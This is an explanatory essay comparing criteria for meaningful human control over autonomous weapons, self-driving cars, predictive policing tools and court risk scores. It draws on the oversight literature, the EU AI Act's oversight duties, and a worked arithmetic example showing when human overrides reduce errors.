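# Criteria for meaningful human control in autonomous vehicles, predictive policing and algorithmic justice

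## Where the idea comes from, and the three settings compared

Meaningful human control over an automated system is control good enough to guide what the system does and to leave some person or body answerable for it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase in 2013. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, software that forecasts crime for the police, and the risk scores that judges consult on bail and sentencing. A human usually remains involved in all three settings. People disagree about what that human must be able to do for their involvement to count as control, and about whether a driver who has two seconds to react needs the same abilities as a judge who has two weeks to decide.

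### The weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works to limit weapons. The British government had told parliament that weapons would always stay under human control. But a doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence said that an aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, provided the system had properly assessed the legal rules. Article 36 replied that "human control" alone promises very little, since some human always sets some parameters of a mission. It called for meaningful control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system proposes a particular object as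 a target. Second, a human must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) credit Article 36 with the first use of the phrase and try to define "meaningful" by asking what it excludes. They imagine a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A human fires every shot, but knows nothing about the target or the consequences and exercises no judgement. Engineers say that a human is "in the loop" when an automated process cannot finish without a human step. The person pressing the button is in the loop but controls nothing that matters. Article 36 (2015) likewise told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer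 gives the instruction.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control, because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. On their account, therefore, whether a person has control depends little on how much machinery stands between that person and the target.

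Horowitz and Scharre were also responding to a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, which in 2014 had asked that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off an attack quickly. They objected that nobody has ever been able to call back a stone from a sling, and that commanders have fired without full awareness since at least the catapult. They ask instead for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. By that standard, a missile that no one can recall may still be under control, because the operator knows beforehand how it will behave.

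Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, briefed delegates at a United Nations meeting in Geneva and took a step that made the idea portable. Before they turned to weapons, they set out what human control over any technology requires:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
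- A human acts in time, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Someone is accountable to a certain standard.

The details are looser than the headings suggest. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from another system or process as well as from a human. Predictability depends partly on the surroundings, so a device that is predictable in one place may not be in another. Accountability also works in advance, because people who know they will face consequences behave differently. Roff and Moyes offered all this as working tools and said that where to draw the line would be a political decision.

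Governments were more receptive to the phrase "meaningful human control" than to a ban on autonomous weapons. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, give three reasons: it left room for some autonomy in military systems, people without technical knowledge could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the old dispute over what "autonomy" means. But in 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear what the human was supposed to control.

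Roff and Moyes's four elements do not mention weapons, and civilian systems raise the same difficulties that prompted them. According to Abbink and colleagues, a system may work too fast for a person to step in or be too opaque for its own designers to understand, and the number of organisations behind it may make it unclear who did what. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) starts from military robots, but one of its opening examples is a driver who died in 2016 when his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a large white truck for the sky. They judge control by whether a system responds to human reasons and whether its outcomes can be traced to a responsible human.

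### Override, predict, trace

Three abilities underlie these lists. To override is to replace, reject or stop what the system does or recommends. To predict is to know in advance how the system will behave in given conditions and where it is likely to fail, well enough to act on that knowledge. To trace is to follow an outcome back to at least one human who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. These abilities correspond roughly to the criteria in the weapons literature. Information supports prediction, and accountability requires tracing. Intervention corresponds to override, although Article 36 asked for a human who starts the attack and said less about one who stops it.

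A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The person in the room with the light bulb can override by refusing to press, but has no basis for deciding when to refuse. An engineer may be good at predicting a fault in a braking system but have no means of stopping the one car in which it appears. An accident investigator can trace a death to a decision taken years earlier but cannot change what happened.

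Override has its own weakness, since people may have the power and not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different decision. Someone who agrees with a sound recommendation is not showing this bias, so a high rate of agreement between people and machines does not prove it. In *Algorithms and Recidivism*, a review of 126 papers on risk tools in criminal justice, Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) found researchers worried about automation bias in judges, and also about "algorithmic aversion", in which judges disregard the tool altogether.

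When tracing fails, it leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because none had enough control or knowledge. Horowitz and Scharre, who write of an "accountability gap", point to the Iraq War of 2003, in which the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. People had designed, bought and deployed the system, but in such a case perhaps no human chose the target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a government could solve the problem by naming someone to take the blame, because criminal responsibility normally requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Punishing a person who lacked them would be unfair, and courts might well refuse.

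### Cars

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE, an engineering standards body, defines the levels by the roles the design gives the human and the system, regardless of what either does in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it acts only for a moment.

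Most arguments about control concern levels 2, 3 and 4. At level 2, partial automation, the system steers and manages speed, while the human watches the road constantly and must be ready to take over with or without warning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic jam assistant that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. From level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. At level 3, conditional automation, it may still issue a transition demand, which is a request that the human take back the driving within a set time. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes level 3 from level 4, high automation, by what happens when the system cannot go on, either because of a malfunction or because the car is leaving the conditions it was built for. A level 3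 system gives the driver some notice and then hands back control, even if the driver is inattentive, whereas a level 4 system has to handle the situation without the driver.

Those conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a driving system is designed to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature designed for freeway traffic jams and one designed for a single neighbourhood in good weather. In Roff and Moyes's terms, the designers claim that the car is predictable within this domain.

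A driving system moves the car, and the car keeps driving unless someone intervenes. Police forecasts and court scores are information, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

### Police forecasts

Place-based prediction estimates where crime will occur. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), which records a June 2024 workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson described three early American tools. One applied an idea from seismology to certain property crimes, which, like earthquakes, tend to be followed by others nearby soon afterwards. It used reports of past crimes and calls for service, but not arrests, to map 500-by-500-foot squares where the risk of a particular crime was high. Police sent patrols to these squares or parked a car there as a deterrent. Another tool added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events, and suggested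 how to allocate patrols. The last looked for physical features that attract crime, such as petrol stations that stay open late, and proposed changes to the place. Ferguson said that many of the early programmes have since ended or changed form, but that police departments now commonly have predictive analytics in their everyday systems.

Person-based prediction estimates who will commit or suffer crime, and the method can be very simple. The sociologist Sarah Brayne described Operation LASER in Los Angeles in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The program gave a person five points each for a violent crime on their record, a documented gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. This produced too long a list, so the department added one point for every contact with the police. Officers received bulletins on the top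 scorers, with instructions to find, stop and question them. Each stop added a point, which made another stop more likely. Chicago's Strategic Subject List was based on a model in which gun violence spreads through social networks, and it included likely victims as well as likely shooters. Officers visited some of those at the top, occasionally with a social worker.

In both cities, officers had wide discretion over what to do with a name. Elizabeth Joh, another law professor, calls this the "handoff problem" in the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025): the software delivers a conclusion, and what officers do with it varies between agencies and between individuals. An officer may even start to focus on a neighbourhood because it appeared in earlier forecasts, even if no current forecast identifies it.

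### Scores and drafts in court

A court risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Developers look at how people with certain characteristics behaved in the past, and the tool groups the defendant with the people most like them. Judges see the score when deciding bail or a sentence, and parole authorities see it when deciding release. It covers only part of what they have to decide. Scaria and colleagues report a finding by Stevenson and Slobogin that age explains more of the variation in scores from COMPAS, a widely used American tool, than any other factor. Being young raises the score, but a judge may also think a young defendant is less to blame.

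The judge remains free to depart from the score, and American courts have relied on that freedom. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a score at sentencing because it was one factor among many, and found no breach of due process. The developer had invoked trade secrecy to prevent inspection of its algorithm.

Drafting aids are newer tools that summarise a case file or propose wording for a ruling, which the judge then edits and signs. A score is separate from the decision, and the judge can accept it or set it aside, whereas a draft ruling is already written as the decision.

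### The settings side by side

The supervising person is the human whose role is to check or correct the system in use, such as a driver, a remote operator, a police officer or a judge. What that person can do depends heavily on the circumstances.

| | Automated car | Police forecast | Court score or draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds, sometimes less | Hours for a patrol plan, moments for a street stop | Minutes at some bail hearings, days or weeks for a judgment |
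| Who supervises | The driver at level 2; the driver on request at level 3; at level 4, if anyone, company staff at a distance | Commanders who assign patrols, and officers on the street | The judge or parole board |
| Does the error become visible? | Usually at once, as a crash or near miss | Seldom | Mostly when it leads to a release |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not after a collision | A patrol can move on; a stop or search has already happened | In part, on appeal or review; time in custody is gone |
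| Who bears it? | Occupants and other road users | Residents of flagged areas, people on lists, victims whom the forecast missed | Defendants and their families, or later victims |
| Is the affected person owed reasons? | Not while the car is driving; an inquiry may follow | For a patrol, no; for a stop, American law requires reasonable suspicion | Usually yes, though the score's formula may be secret |

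Errors are hard to detect in predictive policing because acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If a patrol car stands in a flagged square all evening and no burglary happens, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol worked. Errors are also hard to identify in lists of people. John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND described Chicago's first list to the National Academies workshop. Its 426 members were about 500 times more likely than the average resident to become homicide victims, but only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year were on it. The list therefore missed almost everyone it was meant to find, but a police commander cannot determine from these figures which of the other 423 people should never have been on it.

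In court, mistaken releases come to light far more often than mistaken detentions. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's error becomes known, and sometimes notorious, but nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble and come back for trial.

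## Control as the power of the person on the spot to intervene

The most direct remedy for a system's errors is to have someone there who can catch them. On this view, human control is meaningful when a particular person can detect a fault in time and correct it.

The argument for this form of control is that the supervising person can act after the system has produced an output but before it takes effect. Designers work before anyone knows the particular road or defendant, and auditors work after the crash or detention. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, treats this interval as the most important stage of oversight. Testing cannot replace the person, because designers always assume something about the conditions of use. A self-driving car may rely on road markings, for example, which can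 be missing, damaged or deliberately altered.

The person on the spot may also have information the system lacks. A judge can learn at the hearing that an arrest on the defendant's record belongs to somebody else, and a driver can see a police officer waving traffic through a red light. It is also fair to hold people responsible if they knew of a danger and could have prevented it. A responsibility gap arises when nobody was in that position, so an organisation avoids the gap by putting a capable person there.

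The evidence that people can oversee automated systems effectively is mixed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite operators who caught automated systems' errors, but also people who missed errors or overrode accurate outputs. Ben Green, a critic of oversight policies, wants proof that people can oversee a system before any law relies on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues reply that neither side can make its case without first saying what effective oversight consists of.

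### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They write of "effective" oversight and treat "meaningful" as a synonym. They set out four conditions and argue that a person must meet all of them to be effective.

Causal power is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which here means the system, its output or the harm that may follow. A person with a broken stop button lacks this power, as does someone with the right to object in an office where nobody acts on objections. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". The EDPS describes something close to a pseudo-option in Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but some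 local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. The person needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. This knowledge can have gaps, as long as the person knows enough to reduce the risk.

Self-control means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. Someone who is severely sleep-deprived or on drugs may lack it. A healthy person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles may also lack it if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. A very fast reaction can still be self-controlled, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a colleague.

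Fitting intentions suit the person's role, which means that the person wants to reduce risks and gives other people's interests suitable weight. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This overseer has power, knowledge and self-control but uses them to make the outcome worse.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, so effectiveness is responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist is therefore fully responsible but ineffective. An employee who had no means of knowing about a fault is neither responsible nor effective, and an employer cannot make that employee responsible by changing their job title.

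The power to intervene comes in degrees. Sterz and colleagues say that a person must be effective enough for the context, and deliberately leave open how much that is. This vagueness lets one definition cover both a factory and a courtroom, but the definition therefore cannot settle whether two seconds are enough for a driver to intervene.

### A driver, an officer and a judge

The driver of a partially automated vehicle has causal power as long as there is time to brake or steer. The driver's intentions are rarely a problem, since a crash would endanger the driver too. The driver's knowledge is less complete, because they can see a truck ahead but may have no sign that the software has failed to detect it.

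Self-control is the weak point, because the driver must constantly watch a system that seldom needs help. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, American crash investigators found that her distraction had impaired her reaction, and that Uber's design did too little to detect and counter such distraction. Under Sterz and colleagues' definitions, someone who chooses to watch television has self-control and misuses it, whereas someone whose attention drifts, as anyone's would after hours of uneventful driving, has lost it and so is not responsible.

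A police officer who is given a risk score usually has time to think about it and the power to disregard it. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, though frequent agreement alone does not prove it.

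Police officers more often lack knowledge. An officer who seldom learns whether earlier forecasts were correct cannot learn from experience when to distrust the next one. A person's intentions can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. The Los Angeles officers who received bulletins on high scorers were in a similar position, since their main task was to act on the list and protecting the people on it from error was at best secondary.

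A bail judge has the strongest formal power of the three, because the judge can depart from the score, hears from both sides and can ask questions. But the score can distort how the judge interprets the rest of the case. Sterz and colleagues point to research on anchoring, in which an initial number draws later judgements towards it and makes people notice the facts that fit it. One possible remedy is for judges to form their own view before seeing the score. This would take a few minutes in a courtroom, but nothing similar is possible in a moving car.

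Judges also need to know what the score means. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R, first developed for the police, to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS says judges and officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

Holding the supervising person accountable can weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may accept a doubtful output.

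### What the 2026 framework changes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that builds on the four conditions, and it shares two authors with the earlier paper. Sterz and colleagues consider a person effective if they meet the conditions, but Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A conscientious, well-informed judge with full authority could meet all four conditions without reducing harm.

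Human intervention can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as a driver does after a transition demand. In error detection, the human spots a bad output and decides whether to override it, which is the task of the police officer and the judge. In synergy, the human must correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone often enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone.

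The framework also reduces some of the burden on the person on the spot by adding two slower layers to real-time oversight. In the systemic layer, developers and others watch results across many cases and may retrain the system or redesign the task. In the compliance layer, officials enforce laws and contracts. A supervisor who notices a problem they cannot fix can pass it on. For example, a judge may suspect that a score is too harsh on young defendants but can only correct it one defendant at a time, whereas someone with a year of data can confirm the pattern and have the tool changed.

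For the real-time layer, Gaube and colleagues turn the four conditions into practical questions. Does the relevant information reach the person, can they pick it out, and do they interpret it correctly? Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and is there an intervention that would work without unacceptable downsides? They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It is reasonable to guess that it would also be useful for cars, policing and courts, but they have not applied it there.

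### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns much of this view into law for systems classed as high-risk. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) distinguishes three parties involved in oversight: the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market; the deployer, such as a police force, which uses it professionally; and the individuals whom the deployer appoints to supervise it. Article 14 mainly covers what the provider must build. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, lists five abilities that the supervising person must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

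The person must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies. For a risk score, this would include knowing which population the developers drew their data from. Sterz and colleagues complain that the requirement leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

The next ability is to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest goal, since people can know about the bias and still give in to it. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the law singles out one bias when exhaustion, low motivation and several other biases also affect oversight.

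The person must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A judge needs to know, for example, whether "high risk" means that two defendants in ten miss their court date or six in ten. Article 14 does not mention the system's inputs, although an officer who cannot see which records went into a score is unlikely to notice if one of them is false.

For forecasts and scores, the central ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The last ability, to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure, makes more sense for machines. A judge who switches off a risk tool still has to decide whether to detain the defendant.

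These abilities cover most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for, except fitting intentions, for which they find little direct equivalent in the text. The tool's provider only has to make an override possible, so it would not breach Article 14 even if a court's judges never overrode a score.

A stricter rule applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. The rule works well only if they judge independently. If each person misses half of all false matches, a quarter get through when the two work independently, but half get through when the second simply trusts the first. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk in their hiring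 example, that responsibility could become diffuse between two designated supervisors.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This removes the check in some of the settings where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. Article 26 still provides some protection. Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* explains that when police run biometric identification on recordings after the event, the result alone must not produce adverse legal effects, and police must document each use in the case file.

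Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The most important for this view of control is in its second paragraph, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it and inform others if a risk appears. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that public authorities must comply with registration duties. Deployers must also tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them.

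Corrêa and colleagues think this division of labour gives the technical choices to the wrong party. The provider identifies the oversight measures but may know little about where and on whom the deployer will use the system, and the Act does not require the two to develop these measures together beforehand. The supervising person, whom Corrêa and colleagues call the last and weakest link, then has to make up for whatever the provider did not foresee.

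### When the duties start, and why cars are exempt

Neither article applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it a few days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

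A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act as adopted in 2024 limits this exemption for public authorities, whose systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The 2026 amendment also softened a general duty to make staff literate in AI. Organisations must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level, so the competence of a supervising officer or court official depends more on Article 26.

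These duties apply to police and court systems because Annex III includes law enforcement and the administration of justice. The police entries concern assessments of individuals, so they fit a list of names much better than a map of burglary risk.

Cars fall under Section B of Annex I, which lists products that already have their own approval regimes. For vehicles this is type approval, in which an authority checks a model against technical requirements before the manufacturer may sell it. Under the amended Article 2, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 do not. Instead, the Act amended the vehicle regulations so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The European Union says it uses the same arrangement for aviation to respect the sector's technical features and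 avoid disturbing its existing authorities and procedures. In 2026 it also moved machinery to Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

There is also a practical reason. Police forces and courts can train staff and assign tasks, but most drivers are private individuals. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal activity from the duties of deployers. A private driver would therefore have no duties under Article 26 even if it covered cars. Vehicle regulations and traffic law determine what that driver must be able to do.

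### When overriding reduces errors

Regulators will have to decide how to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well people perform. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a judge is able to override a score, but needs a trial to find out whether the judge's overrides do more good than harm.

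For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is short. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The person overrides wrong outputs with probability h and right outputs with probability f. Overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a right one creates a new error. The share of wrong decisions therefore changes from e to

e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f

Errors fall only when e × h is greater than (1 − e) × f, which means that more than half of the person's overrides must be correct.

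In an invented example, a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong (e = 0.10). The person overseeing it catches half of these errors (h = 0.5), so 50 remain. If the person also overrides 4 per cent of the 900 right outputs, this adds 36 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 86. At 8 per cent it adds 72, and the total rises to 122. The break-even point is about 5.6 per cent. In the second case, the person leaves 92 per cent of the right outputs alone but still adds more errors than they remove, because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones.

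It is harder for a person to reduce errors by intervening when the system is more accurate. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and the person still catches half of them, errors fall only if the person wrongly overrides less than about 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

One remedy is to show the person fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select the outputs worth reviewing, and describe classifiers that decide automatically when their confidence is high and otherwise give a human a short list to choose from. Suppose such a filter selects 250 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors. The person who wrongly overrides 8 per cent of right outputs now corrects 40 errors and adds about 14, leaving about 74 instead of 122. The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 20 errors.

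So far every error has counted equally. In practice, releasing a dangerous defendant and detaining a harmless one are different harms, and the relative weight given to each can reverse the result. Suppose the system recommends release in all 1,000 invented cases and is wrong in 100 of them. The judge can then override it only by ordering detention, so each correct override prevents a mistaken release and each incorrect one causes a mistaken detention.

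| | No overrides | f = 0.04 | f = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken releases | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Mistaken detentions | 0 | 36 | 72 |
| All errors | 100 | 86 | 122 |
| Total cost if a mistaken release counts double | 200 | 136 | 172 |
| Total cost if a mistaken detention counts double | 100 | 122 | 194 |

The judge in the last column makes more errors than the system alone, but still reduces the total harm if a mistaken release is twice as bad as a mistaken detention. The more careful judge in the middle column makes fewer errors than the system, but increases the total harm if a mistaken detention is worse than a mistaken release. In general, intervention reduces the total harm when e × h, multiplied by the harm of each error removed, exceeds (1 − e) × f, multiplied by the harm of each error added.

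For a driver, missing a fault is usually much more harmful than intervening needlessly. Needless braking is a nuisance and occasionally causes a rear-end collision, but failing to brake for a pedestrian can kill. If a missed fault is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless intervention, a driver who catches half of the faults prevents more harm than they cause, even when only one situation in 1,000 is a fault and the driver brakes needlessly in almost half of the others.

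No such ratio is obvious for a police stop or a bail decision. Someone has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one shooting, or how many days in jail to prevent one missed court date. If a legislature or court does not set the ratio openly, each officer and judge will apply their own. A judge who hears only about mistaken releases is then likely to detain too many people.

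## Control as a system that answers to human reasons

If a legislature decided how many days in jail it would accept to prevent one missed court date, engineers could build that ratio into a risk tool. The tool would then carry out a human decision even when no judge overrode it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven understand control in roughly this way. A person who can intervene may help a system respond to human reasons, but on their view the power to intervene is not itself control.

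### Guidance control

The account comes from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have ordinary causes, such as upbringing and brain processes. Present-day compatibilists base this responsibility on a person's ability to control their actions rationally. This tradition suits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven because it does not tie responsibility to a special power that only humans have. Delegating a decision to a machine therefore does not automatically end anyone's responsibility for it.

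This account of control starts from the theory of guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that leads to it meets two conditions. The first is that the process must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see a person in the street who needs help, recognise that they ought to go out, and still be unable to leave the house.

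The process must also be the agent's own. People make it their own by seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and cannot blame the coin for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons are someone else's.

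Fischer and Ravizza described processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to include the machines through which people act and the operators and interfaces around them. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what responsiveness means for a machine. They imagine a viewer watching Federer about to beat Nadal in a Wimbledon final. While the viewer is making coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees him serve for the match, turns off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but it is not knowledge, because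 the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

Besides a true belief, Nozick therefore requires two conditionals. For any fact P:

- If P were false, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P, even if other circumstances were somewhat different.

An image classifier can fail this test while appearing to work. One classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and sorted new pictures without error. But most of the wolves in the pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to tell them from huskies on both snow and grass. A tester could not find the problem by measuring accuracy on the available pictures, and would have to change the background while keeping the animal the same.

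Control requires a system to track both facts and reasons. If a commander uses a weapon system to find out whether children are present at a target, it must report children when they are there and not otherwise. If the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour must change with them. This must hold however many layers of software and hardware lie between the human and the effect. These requirements do not exclude probabilistic systems, but someone has to set a reasonable reliability threshold for each purpose.

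### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash. The driver is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. If someone else had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person.

Responsibility for what a complex machine does can be traced to many people. Modern aircraft have collision avoidance systems, to which pilots normally defer in a split-second emergency. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, pilots should check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check may be responsible for a later collision, even if nobody in the cockpit could have prevented it at that point. But pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may lie with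 that person. Designers have to make the pilots' checks feasible.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. If these two kinds of understanding are split between people, there is still a responsibility gap. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

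*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes the same split in cars. A manufacturer may know the limits of its software and of human attention but use its terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers, who accept that responsibility and overestimate the car. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar concern from a focus group of eleven Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the assistance features in their cars.

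### Control without an operator, and control for bad ends

Neither condition requires an operator at the controls. The system may track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers, and the person who satisfies the tracing condition may have finished their work years earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a controller can be far away in time and space, so they disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons who insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They add that present military procedures do not guarantee control, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough.

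Changing the surroundings can also provide control. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on a road that gives automated vehicles their own lane.

More automation can therefore mean more human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue this from the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on its "autopilot" setting hit a lorry. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, because it would have slowed down if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not fulfil that intention once he had stopped paying attention. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had no means of detecting that he would not step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. A more capable car would have done more of the driving and been more responsive to what he wanted.

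A system under control may still serve bad ends. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it responds to her reasons, and she is plainly to blame. By the same logic, a police chief who wanted to drive homeless people out of a city centre could have excellent control over a patrol map.

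### From distant reasons to near ones

A car's movement usually has several reasons behind it. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. The closest are intentions such as "steer right now" or "brake", followed by manoeuvres and plans for the trip, with laws and social values the most distant.

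The lower part of the scale corresponds to John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into operating the controls, manoeuvring and planning the trip. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add norms and values, and with them people outside the car, such as legislators. Distant reasons are generally more complex than near ones and take effect through the near ones. Only the order of reasons matters, so if someone on Earth wants to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, that wish is still the nearest reason even though the vehicle may respond 14 minutes late.

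They suggest two simple rules to illustrate how a system could handle conflicts between reasons. The system responds to a near reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one. It then responds to the nearest of the remaining reasons.

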